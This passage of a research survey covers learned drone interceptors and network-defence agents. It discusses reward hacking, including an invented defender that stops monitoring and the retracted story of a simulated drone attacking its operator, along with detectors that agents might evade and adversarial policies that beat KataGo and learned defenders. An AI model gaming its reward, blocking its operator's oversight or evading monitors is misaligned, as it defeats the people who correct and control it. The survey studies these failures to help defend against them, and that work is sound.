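| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 |
| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 |

An attempt counted as an interception if the interceptor passed within 3 metres of the moving virtual target. The closest pass was within 0.3 metres. Two other attempts missed by a few metres. The researchers aborted two more when the interceptor steered away, probably because the filter had produced estimates far outside anything in the policy's training.

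In the real engagements, the target followed a rectangular route while its pilot added evasive movements. Another pilot aimed the interceptor at the target, checked that the camera had detected something, and switched on the policy. In the three successful engagements, the pilots took over at the last moment to avoid a collision.

The exact distances between the two aircraft are unknown because the target's flight log was corrupted soon after launch. The researchers estimated distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres from still images. The aircraft probably came closer than this, since the interceptor was still approaching in the video. A pass at 5.6 metres counted as a miss in the virtual tests, so the virtual and real-flight success rates don't measure quite the same thing. Three successes in six attempts are also compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 80%.

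The flights show that a policy trained entirely in simulation can control a real aircraft and use its onboard camera to bring it close to another moving aircraft. The researchers did not test pure pursuit or proportional navigation in flight, so the results don't show whether the policy does this better than a classical guidance rule.

### Problems that appeared outside the simulator

In early flights, one problem unrelated to aerodynamics was that the aircraft's software sent data to the policy at half the rate used in training, or less. Matching the two rates was one of the main steps towards successful flight.

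Another problem came from giving earlier policies the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In training, this time never exceeded the length of an episode. In flight, the controller ran continuously while the pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the time soon exceeded any value from training and the policy became unpredictable. The researchers removed the input, which had not helped the policy make decisions.

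Ending each training episode when the interceptor reached its target also caused a problem, because the policy never learned what to do next. In the virtual tests, the aircraft flew through the target and then turned violently to get it back in view.

The largest error was in the simulator's physics equations, which mixed accelerations measured relative to the ground with accelerations measured relative to the aircraft. This created a false force that opposed every turn and made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The researchers discovered the error only after the successful flights and kept the same policy so that their results would remain comparable. The policy performed slightly worse in the corrected simulator than in the original one.

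Van Hamersveld and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy is robust. That is reasonable, but the error was also fortunate, because the real aircraft turned more easily than the simulated one. If the simulated aircraft had turned too easily, the policy might have relied on turns that the real one could not make. The result also shows that a successful flight is weak evidence that the simulator is correct.

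In the first engagement with the real aircraft, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft, which the people on the ground had also mistaken for the target when they switched the policy on. The filter's estimates looked like those of a normal approach, so nothing in the policy's inputs revealed the mistake. Training had included many missed detections but no false ones. The network defender trained on perfect alerts was also trained without false ones. An interceptor that makes this mistake could hit an uninvolved aircraft.

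Such errors are harder to notice because the interceptor can keep flying without detections. In that engagement, it flew normally for several seconds after losing the object. In another, the same ability helped it find the real target again after the camera had detected nothing for at least 1.7 seconds.

### The unexplained rudder movements

In simulation and in flight, the policy kept moving the rudder from side to side, which visibly swung the aircraft's nose left and right even in level flight. The swings became smaller as the target appeared to get closer. When the researchers gave the policy false distances, the size of the swings depended on the false distance rather than the real one.

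They tested several explanations:

- The policy might have been viewing the target from different angles to judge its distance. But with a perfect camera, which left almost no error in the position estimate, the swings stayed the same.
- The swings might have widened the camera's view and helped it find a lost target. But the policy found lost targets about as well without them.
- Flying partly sideways might have acted as a brake. But airspeeds were similar with and without the swings.
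- The error in the simulator's physics might have caused them. The researchers consider this unlikely, because taking away the rudder hurt the policy less in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one.

When the researchers replaced the policy's rudder control with an ordinary stabiliser, the interception rate did not fall significantly. They suspect that the swings increase some part of the reward, but could not confirm this. The swings seem to have done little harm here, but the researchers could not explain them even with the network, the simulator and the full reward function, so they would also have had trouble predicting when the swings might become dangerous.

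### Targets that learn to escape

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) used PPO to train two simulated quadcopters against each other. One carried a net and learned to catch the other, which learned to escape. The researchers compared the learned pursuer with pure pursuit and with a version of proportional navigation adapted to quadcopters, in two arenas and against different evaders. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a catch.

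| Arena and pursuer | Hovering target | Rule-based evader | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Large, proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Large, learned | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |
| Small, pure pursuit | 96.4% | 19.5% | 58.3% |
| Small, proportional navigation | 97.4% | 19.6% | 37.7% |
| Small, learned | 90.7% | 71.8% | 78.8% |

The learned pursuer did best against the learned evader in both arenas, but in the large arena it failed to catch a stationary target in about four out of five episodes. Gavin and colleagues think it flew as though the target might dart away, because the evader in training was always fleeing and the pursuer had rarely met a stationary target. A defender that fails against a hovering drone is not ready for use, even if it performs well against a harder, fleeing target.

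The learned pursuer's advantage against moving targets also depends partly on the arena's walls. The classical rules don't account for these boundaries, and in the large arena pure pursuit crashed or left the arena in 73.5% of episodes against the learned evader. The learned pursuer was trained to avoid the boundaries, a skill that would matter much less in open sky.

Gavin and colleagues then flew the learned pursuer on a real quadcopter in an indoor arena. In a 28-second flight, it caught the evader seven times without crashing. But the evader was simulated, and a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, supplied the quadcopter's exact position. The policy had trained without domain randomisation, so one short flight can succeed without it. Gavin and colleagues still found their policies sensitive to simulator errors and recommend adding domain randomisation.

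In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained both pursuers and evaders with domain randomisation, each against a collection of earlier opponents, and flew them on real quadcopters weighing about 40 grams. Across 42 flights, they tried several combinations of learned, rule-based and human-controlled aircraft. Their main pursuer caught its target in 27 of its 31 flights, including all five against a hovering target and 10 of 13 against learned evaders. It left the permitted area in two of the three flights in which it failed to catch a learned evader.

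Unlike van Hamersveld and colleagues' flights, these also tested a classical rule. A pursuer using proportional navigation failed to catch the main learned evader in both of its flights, while the main learned pursuer caught that evader five times out of five. However, the classical pursuer had a strict speed limit and peaked at 2.0 metres per second, compared with 3.1 for the learned pursuer. The researchers had also tuned the classical pursuer only against simpler evaders. It is therefore unclear whether the learned pursuer did better because of its guidance or its speed.

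The pursuer made a catch by coming within 15 centimetres of the evader. The bonus for a catch was smaller if the pursuer arrived too fast, to discourage violent collisions, and half of the recorded catches happened at a closing speed below about 0.7 metres per second. A slow approach would suit a drone that catches intruders near an airport. The interceptors in Ukraine ram their targets or explode beside them, so they gain little from a slow approach and could lose the target by slowing down.

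Motion capture again supplied the positions, in a space of only 3.6 by 4.8 metres. The indoor studies therefore tested targets that had learned to escape, but the pursuers did not have to detect them. The outdoor study tested a real camera, but its target had not been trained to escape. In Gavin and Bronz's work, a team of pursuer drones also receives the target's position directly, and it has flown only in simulation.

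### Chasing with less information

The remaining simulation studies help show which information a policy needs. In *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning*, Giral, Gomez and Le Clainche (2024) trained a winged pursuer that was given the target's relative position and velocity. It received a large reward for a catch and a small penalty at each step that grew with distance from the target. They compared several learning algorithms, training each for a million steps. PPO failed to learn the task, but this is weak evidence against PPO, since Gavin and colleagues used two billion steps.

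DreamerV3, which learns a world model as FOE-Dreamer does for network defence, performed best. Against a randomly moving target, which was not part of its training, it averaged a return of 1,849 out of a maximum of 2,000. The runner-up, TQC, averaged 1,420. When the researchers added heavy noise to the sensors, DreamerV3 still averaged 1,628, but TQC fell to −330. Giral and colleagues attribute the difference to DreamerV3's memory, which lets it combine several noisy observations, whereas TQC had only the latest one.

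The study didn't test whether its approach works in real applications, though Giral calls it especially promising for them in laSexta's *La IA permite interceptar drones no autorizados en el espacio aéreo*, a Spanish news report on the study. It included no real flights and no camera that could lose the target. It also compared the learning algorithms only with one another, so it doesn't show whether pure pursuit would have done as well.

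In *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics*, Anoruo, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave their policy only the direction to the intruder, not the distance, as might be the case for an aircraft with ordinary cameras. A network with memory inferred the intruder's motion from changes in that direction. During training, the simulator used the true positions to penalise sideways drift between the two aircraft and reward a shrinking gap. The penalty is based on the same principle as proportional navigation, that a steady line of sight leads to a collision. The policy learned this principle from its training signal, whereas engineers normally write it into the controller.

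Anoruo and colleagues also trained their network differently from PPO, which learns by trial and error. They wrote the equations of flight in a form that let them calculate how a small change in each command would affect the rest of the chase, then used those calculations to adjust the network directly. With a simplified flight model, this method intercepted more intruders than PPO did, and its advantage grew with the intruder's speed.

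The choice of flight model made an even clearer difference. The simplified model treats the aircraft as a point that can accelerate in any direction, but a real quadcopter has to tilt first. Anoruo and colleagues trained one policy on each model and tested both policies on the fuller model. The policy trained on the fuller model caught about 60% of intruders flying at up to 8 metres per second, while the policy trained on the simplified model caught about 30%. Training took 137 minutes with the fuller model and 10 minutes with the simplified one.

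The policy trained on the simplified model did worse despite domain randomisation. That model treated the aircraft as a point, so the policy could not learn from variations in weight that a real aircraft needs time to tilt. Randomisation can make a policy tolerate wrong values for effects the simulator includes, but it can't be relied on to make up for effects the simulator leaves out. Anoruo and colleagues' own simulation left out changes in the intruders' speed, moments when the interceptor loses sight of them, and errors in the direction readings. The researchers have not yet tested the policy on a real aircraft.

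## How do agents earn reward without doing the job?

Reward hacking, or earning high reward in an unintended way, has two sources. One is a flawed reward, which leaves out something that matters or gives it the wrong weight, so the best way to earn reward isn't the best way to do the job. The other is a flawed simulator, where an action has effects that it would not have in reality. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides its examples along similar lines, into AI systems that game the training signal and systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. The two flaws need different repairs, because correcting one still leaves the agent able to exploit the other.

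### A defender that stops looking

In an invented example of the flawed score, a network defender loses 1 point for each compromise it detects and chooses at every step whether to monitor the network. Monitoring finds 0.3 compromises per step on average, and the defender cleans each machine as soon as it finds an intruder on it. Over 100 steps, a defender that always monitors scores 100 × 0.3 × (−1) = −30, while one that never monitors detects nothing and scores 0. Training therefore favours the defender that never monitors, which leaves the intruder in the network.

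One repair is to use the simulator's own record of which machines the attacker controls and subtract 1 point per compromised machine per step. The monitoring defender still scores −30, since each compromise lasts only one step. Without monitoring, the compromises accumulate, and on a large enough network the score is −0.3 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = −1,515. The penalty has to apply at every step because the attacker makes 30 compromises either way, so counting each one once would give both defenders −30. But nobody knows the true state of a live network, so the designers could neither continue training there with this reward nor use it to check the defender.

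Another repair keeps the original penalty and adds 0.4 points for each step of monitoring.

| Reward | Always monitors | Never monitors |
|---|---|---|
| −1 per detected compromise | −30 | 0 |
| −1 per compromised machine per step, from the true state | −30 | −1,515 |
| −1 per detected compromise, +0.4 per step of monitoring | +10 | 0 |

This works on a live network, but only if the bonus exceeds the number of detections per step, which depends on the attacker. If detections rise to 0.5 per step, monitoring scores −50 + 40 = −10, and the defender again does better by not monitoring, this time during a heavier attack. A much larger bonus would prevent that. But if monitoring took up a turn the defender could have used to clean a machine, a large bonus could make the defender keep monitoring while the intruder spread.

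### Why almost any reward can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call the training reward the proxy and compare it with the true reward, which captures what the designers want. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is again the average return. In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true return. In the monitoring example, that change is to stop monitoring.

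A proxy reward that omits part of the job can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets points for only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If it gets a point for only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would value twice as much.

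Harmless proxies become very rare when the agent can vary its behaviour continuously. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it in that state, with later occasions counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function defines a direction in which the return rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward define different directions, a policy that gives every action some probability can shift those probabilities slightly to raise one return while lowering the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

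Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, because these can also vary continuously. Harmless proxies do exist for a finite list of policies, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' frequencies not all lie on a single line.

The definition counts every reversal, however small, including those that training would almost certainly never reach. Solving climate change instead of washing the dishes would count as a reversal, but Skalse and colleagues don't expect a dishwashing agent to discover how to do that. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Almost every network defender has a hackable reward in this sense, so meeting the definition doesn't show that a defender is actually hacking its reward.

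Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, which makes them reasonable targets for training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For network defence, the reference could be the playbook that analysts already follow. A correlated score would then be hackable if training on it produced a worse defender than the playbook.

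### When the simulator is wrong

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same idea to simulators. Here the reward is correct, but the simulator predicts the wrong consequences. The simulator is exploitable if one policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality. Exploitation means that training picked the wrong policy. A sim-to-real gap doesn't always have that effect, because a policy might lose half its return outside the simulator and still be the best one available.

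The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent can vary its behaviour continuously. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies guarantees that a harmless reward error exists, but doesn't guarantee the same for simulator errors. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan before a relaxed form of exploitation becomes possible. A network defender with a short horizon would neglect intruders who wait.

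The CAGE 2 simulator contained errors that a defender could have exploited. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) found in *CybORG++* that some exploits failed on hosts where they should have worked, that the simulator treated one type of decoy as another, and that the defender's observations omitted many attacks on certain hosts. Only some types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. A defender whose decoys happened to steer the attacker towards the other exploits could have scored higher without protecting the network any better.

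Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced the defenders' strategies, but they don't show that any defender benefited from them. Bates and colleagues report that updates in August 2022, a month after the competition closed, fixed two bugs. One made an exploit fail on two user hosts, and the other falsely indicated at the start of each game that the attacker had scanned every host. The winning defender had trained with both bugs, so Bates and colleagues retrained it.

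### What two leading defenders did

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) checked what individual actions achieved. They ran the first- and third-placed CAGE 2 entries for 1,000 games with each combination of attacker and game length, and recorded the true state of each host before every defender move. When the attacker and defender acted on different hosts, each change had only one possible cause.

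In games with an active attacker, about 56% of the winner's actions were Removes. Remove works only while the attacker has ordinary user access, but only about one Remove in 215 (0.26% of all the winner's actions) was on a host in that state. Both entries also overused Restore. About 65% to 70% of their Restores were on hosts where the attacker had only user access, so Remove would have worked just as well without Restore's one-point penalty.

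The useless Removes don't fit the formal definition of reward hacking, because they earned the winner no extra reward. CAGE 2 deducts no points for Remove or Sleep, so using Remove on a clean host earns the same reward as doing nothing. Some of these Removes may even have been sensible precautions, since the simulator sometimes failed to report an attack and trying Remove on a host that looked clean carried no penalty.

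The unnecessary Restores are even less like reward hacking, because each one lowered the defender's score. They may have been a crude form of caution. Claypoole and colleagues found that for every exploit that gave the attacker administrator access directly, three or four gave only user access. A defender that restored a host after every successful exploit, without checking the level of access, would use Restore unnecessarily 75% to 80% of the time, which is not far above the rate they observed.

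The frequent use of Remove could be judged differently on a real network. Claypoole and colleagues point out that both Remove and Restore can disrupt users, and that the penalty should depend on how many users are affected and what kind of users they are. If Remove often interrupted people's work, a defender that used it on more than half its turns would be a bad defender but would still score well, because the reward has no penalty for Remove. Even a penalty of 0.1 per Remove would deduct 5.6 points over 100 steps, about a third of the retrained winner's total loss.

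To distinguish hacking from inefficiency, a researcher could replay the same games with every useless Remove changed to Sleep. If the training reward stayed the same, the Removes were only inefficient. If the reward fell but an independent measure of the network's health and its users' work improved, the defender had been hacking. Retraining with a small penalty for Remove, or in the corrected simulator, would then help show whether the score or the simulator was the cause. Claypoole and colleagues did not run these tests.

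### The drone that never attacked its operator

A widely repeated story from 2023 comes from a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's original summary, quoted in Willison (2023), described a simulated test of a drone trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. In that account, the drone attacked the operator who was refusing permission, because training had reinforced destroying the sites. According to PolitiFact, Hamilton said that after further training not to kill the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used.

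No such test took place. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) reports that Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek called the scenario "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's correction, in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the thought experiment came from outside the military.

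The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has learned this behaviour, or of how likely one is to learn it. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and the story is a reasonable illustration of a flawed score. The operator's refusals can only reduce the drone's reward, just as detections can only reduce the defender's reward in the monitoring example, so each agent gains by blocking that information. A penalty for killing the operator removes one way of doing this, but the drone could still destroy the tower that relays the operator's commands.

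However, the drone could learn this by trial and error only under conditions that the story assumes. The simulator would have to let the drone destroy the operator and the tower, and the drone would have to try attacking them during training. The drone would also have to remain free to strike after losing contact. If it could not fire without permission, destroying the tower would earn it no reward.

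### How common is it?

Most documented cases come from games and robots. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting bonuses instead of following the track, and a robot that appeared to grasp an object by putting itself between the object and the camera. They also cite a study by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine tasks and found hacking in five. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, both useful and harmful. In one, an AI appeared to succeed in a video game by seeking out drug-induced hallucinations within it. Collections like this show that hacking happens in many settings, but they don't measure how often.

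In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to measure how often reward hacking occurs. Three experts labelled 2,156 training episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate was 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in simulated robot tasks. The overall rate is a poor estimate for ordinary training because the researchers designed three of their 15 environments to provoke hacking. None of the 15 involved network defence or drone interception.

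Clear cases of defensive agents earning reward without doing the job are hard to find. The CSET report's agent that switches off every system and Hamilton's drone are both hypothetical. The interceptor's unexplained rudder movements might increase its reward, but nobody has confirmed this. The closest case is probably the sparse-negative reward in Yawning Titan, which could give defenders a perfect return while the attacker held much of the network. Even there, the reward only failed to distinguish bad defenders from good ones.

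CybORG's reward function may make some kinds of reward hacking less likely. It has no bonuses that an agent could collect by repeating the same actions. The penalties for compromised hosts are also meant to depend on the true state of the network, so a defender can't avoid them by not checking for compromises.

But researchers could also have missed many cases. Hundreds of pointless Removes are visible only in the logs, so they are harder to notice than a boat going in circles on a screen. Hicks and colleagues note that studies of network defence typically report the average reward and how much it varies. These figures can't reveal reward hacking, because an agent that hacks its reward scores well. The shortage of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that defensive agents rarely hack their rewards.

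### Ways to catch it

One remedy is to score the agent independently of the training reward. The ground truth score that Bates and colleagues developed would immediately show that a defender had stopped monitoring. Such a score is most useful when researchers track it throughout training. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

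An independent score can also become a target. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. A team that trains 25 defenders and keeps the one with the best ground truth score is optimising for that score too.

A score calculated in the same simulator also can't reveal the simulator's mistakes. If an exploit fails there when it should succeed, the independent score counts the host as clean too. Hicks and colleagues therefore advise checking a simulator's observations, actions and rewards against emulated or real systems.

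Comparing two simulators is a weaker check. Emerson and colleagues tested MiniCAGE against the original CAGE 2 simulator with six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders, each playing 500 games, and found an almost perfect correlation between the scores. But training can lead a policy to exploit a rare simulator error that barely affects those six averages.

Event-level audits, such as the one by Claypoole and colleagues, can find problems that nobody thought to include in a score. They used to require detailed knowledge of CybORG's code. *CybORGView* (Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2026) presents a web interface that records the true network, the defender's view of it and both sides' actions at every step. It also charts how often the defender uses each action. If a defender stopped monitoring, a user could see its view of the network stay clean while intruders took over the real one.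 The tool works only after training has finished, and Tholl and colleagues did not test whether it helps people find faults. Users also have to interpret the results, since a defender that uses Remove for 56% of its actions could be reward hacking or just inefficient.

Hicks and colleagues also recommend simpler rewards tied directly to the goal, but simplicity alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. In the monitoring example, the defender can hack the original reward even though it has only one term.

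Shihab and colleagues tested how reward design affects hacking in 600 training runs. Rewards closely aligned with the true objective reduced the frequency of hacking by 31.2%, the largest effect, and complex rewards increased it by 9.4%. Both results support the advice from Hicks and colleagues. Dense rewards reduced hacking by 18.7% compared with sparse ones, which seems to conflict with the case for sparse rewards in network defence, but the studies measured different things. Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines, and their best sparse rewards were closely aligned with the goal and available from the first step. Shihab and colleagues counted hacking in five custom environments. The results suggest that alignment with the goal matters more than how often the agent receives a reward.

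Shihab and colleagues also built six automated detectors. One flags an episode when the ratio of the training reward to the true objective departs from its normal value, and another when the correlation between the two falls sharply. The others detect unusual sequences of actions, impossible scores or interference with the reward itself. Among the episodes that experts had labelled, 78.4% of those flagged involved hacking, and the detectors caught 81.7% of all hacking.

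At those rates, 213 of every 1,000 episodes would involve hacking. The detectors would catch 174 of these, miss 39 and raise about 48 false alarms. They would be much less useful where hacking is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 episodes involved hacking, equally sensitive detectors would catch about eight and raise about 60 false alarms, so only about one warning in eight would be correct.

Shihab and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that the detectors need a well-defined true objective. In a network simulator, designers could use an independent score, but on a live network they would again lack the true state. In controlled tests, combined countermeasures, including changes to the reward and constraints on behaviour, reduced reward hacking by 54.6% but also reduced performance by 9.1%. Shihab and colleagues expect worse trade-offs in real use, partly because agents may learn to evade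 the detectors.

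## What happens when the attacker adapts to the agent?

Most scores for network defenders come from games against scripted attackers, such as B-line and Meander. A scripted attacker does much the same things whether or not they work, so the defender's average depends on the situations the script produces. An attacker who studies the defender can choose the situation. Suppose a defender stops every intrusion except those that use one unusual sequence of moves. If a script produces that sequence once in a hundred games, the defender scores 99%. An attacker who has discovered the sequence will use it in every game, and the defender's score will fall to 0%.

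McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They judged that 23 of these failed to deal with changing conditions, most often because the researchers treated other parties, such as the attacker, as fixed. They also trained defenders in MiniCAGE and changed the attacker afterwards:

| Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
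|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

The B-line specialist lost more than five times as many points to Meander as to B-line. A defender trained against both attackers did better than either specialist did against the attacker it hadn't trained against. A defender that had learned to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. In all these tests, the attacker followed a script rather than looking for weaknesses.

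### Ways to attack a learned defender

An attacker can behave in ways that the defender never met in training. Researchers call such behaviour an adversarial policy when a second learning agent discovers it by practising against a fixed opponent. The policy can succeed without being good at the game in general, as long as it leads its victim into situations that the victim's training didn't prepare it for.

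An attacker can also manipulate what the defender observes. In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) worry more about indirect than direct manipulation. In the indirect kind, an intruder uses the machines it controls to produce genuine but misleading records. They consider it unrealistic to assume, as many studies do, that an attacker can directly alter what a network defender observes, because encryption and other ordinary measures can protect the logs. Similarly, the interceptor that chased a bird or another aircraft in the outdoor tests might also chase a decoy.

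Poisoning corrupts the experience the defender learns from, so it learns a bad policy. If the defender trains only in a simulator and never changes afterwards, the attacker would have to reach the developers' systems to do this, but if it keeps learning on the live network, anything an intruder does there becomes training data. This is a drawback of Nyberg and colleagues' suggestion to narrow the sim-to-real gap by adjusting a simulator-trained policy with data from the real network.

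### Deception in a ten-machine network

Molina-Markham and colleagues, at the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, built a simulator called FARLAND to study such attacks. In their example, an intruder tries to steal valuable files from a network of ten machines. At each step, the defender picks a machine and either isolates it or moves it to an existing or newly created network. The defender sees counts of events such as file transfers, failed requests and scans. The reward favours trapping the intruder in a fake network and penalises isolating or trapping machines not involved in the attack.

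Against an ordinary intruder, the most successful defender learned to let the theft happen in the fake network, and its average reward approached 1. When the intruder could also take actions that resembled those of normal users, a defender trained against it with the same algorithm and settings never learned a suitable policy, and the intruder stole the real files in most episodes.

The deception was present throughout training, so the experiment is closer to poisoning than to an attack on a trained defender. It is also a small demonstration, as the researchers published learning curves for the deceptive intruder with only one of their three algorithms. Some settings produced poor defenders even without deception, so a better-tuned learner might have coped. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021), the group's longer paper on FARLAND, presents the result as a simple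 example of the danger.

### Attackers that train against a fixed defender

In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer (2024) tested a fully trained defender. She had trained it with PPO for four million steps against both scripted attackers in the CAGE 2 network, with simulated users present. An earlier version had used Restore on nearly half its turns, so she raised the penalty for that action from 1 point to 5. The defender performed about as well as the twelfth-placed entry in the competition.

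She then froze the defender and trained an attacker against it. The attacker could not see inside the defender's network or alter its observations, and it could use only the moves that the simulator allows. It practised for 600,000 steps against a defender that did nothing but monitor, then for two million against the real one. Meijer tested each attacker in 1,000 games of 100 steps:

| Attacker | Defender's score | Games in which the attacker controlled the operational server | Games in which it disrupted the server |
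|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | −27.5 | 0% | 0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Learned | −119.3 | 99.7% | 40.6% |

In most of its games, the learned attacker reached the server and the defender restored it just in time. When Meijer extended the games to 150 steps, the share with a disruption rose to about half. The attacker used the same types of action as the scripts, but it sometimes returned to parts of the network it no longer needed, which drew the defender's responses away from the important machines.

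This result covers one attacker against one average defender. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) tested stronger attackers against five learned defenders. They trained a language model to write attack programs for the simulators, with a separate version for each defender. For comparison, they trained an ordinary PPO attacker against each. The table gives the defenders' scores, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

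| Defender | Scripted attacker | PPO attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL, version 3 | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| H-MARL, version 4 | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Separate PPO defenders | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| Cyberwheel's PPO defender | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

The first four defenders play CAGE 4, where Trident increased their losses by 628% on average. KEEP lost about ten times as many points to Trident as to the scripted attacker. This was still far below the 6,593 points that an undefended network loses to the scripted attacker, so the defence was not useless. In Cyberwheel, both learned attackers eliminated practically all of the defender's reward.

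A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defender is robust, although a successful one does prove a weakness. One version of H-MARL did much better against the PPO attacker than against the scripted attacker, even though the PPO attacker had trained specifically to beat it. The PPO attacker had learned badly, but a team that had run only this test might have concluded that its defender was robust.

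### What happened to the Go programs

Network simulators have bugs, and their scores combine several kinds of harm, so it can be hard to tell what an attack has exploited. The board game Go has neither problem, since its rules are exact, both players see the whole board, and one of them wins. Programs also play Go far better than any human, so generally poor play can't explain a weakness.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, which it could query without limit but whose weights it could not read. The adversary used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

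The adversary that beats KataGo is a weak Go player that amateurs can defeat. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. An earlier attack by Wang and colleagues got KataGo to end the game too early. They blocked it with a hand-written rule and trained against KataGo again, which produced the ring attack.

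Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In one, KataGo's developer had started adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training, and the updated program never lost to the original adversary. But after the researchers trained that adversary further against the updated program, its win rate rose to 92%. The extra training used 8% of the computing spent on the defence.

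For the next repair, the researchers ran nine rounds, in each of which they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the latest KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat every earlier adversary when allowed a modest amount of search. They then trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. The third repair replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer. The resulting program lost 78% of its games to a retrained version of the ring attack.

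The repairs helped somewhat. The new adversary won only 4% of games against the KataGo from the nine rounds when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one known attack also took little computing. Finding attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

A network defender is probably easier to exploit than KataGo, because it is much less skilled, sees only part of the network, and has to avoid disrupting innocent users. Its main advantage is that an intruder may have no copy to practise on. This protection is limited if an intruder can steal the agent from a machine it protects, as the CSET report warned, or buy the same product. An intruder might not even need a copy, since Wang and colleagues found that their adversary could beat other Go programs it had never trained against.

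### Rock, paper, scissors

If a defender learns too little from a fixed attacker, it can train against one that also learns. In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. When the two sides have different roles, as in network defence, an attacker and a defender train against each other, like the pursuers and evaders in the drone experiments. KataGo learned through self-play and still had weaknesses, so this kind of training alone doesn't remove every weakness.

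Training against an adapting attacker may not make a defender harder to beat. Suppose two programs take turns learning rock-paper-scissors, each training only against the other's latest policy. One always plays rock, so the other learns to play paper. The first then switches to scissors, the second to rock, and so on. After six changes, the sequence starts again. Each change gave the learner a 100% win rate against its current opponent, but neither program has become any harder to beat. Something similar could happen in a network if a defender learned to stop fast attacks, then forgot how while learning to stop slow ones. *PoolFlip* (2025), which introduces a simulated contest for control of shared resources, warns that training against one opponent after another can cause large swings in strategy like these.

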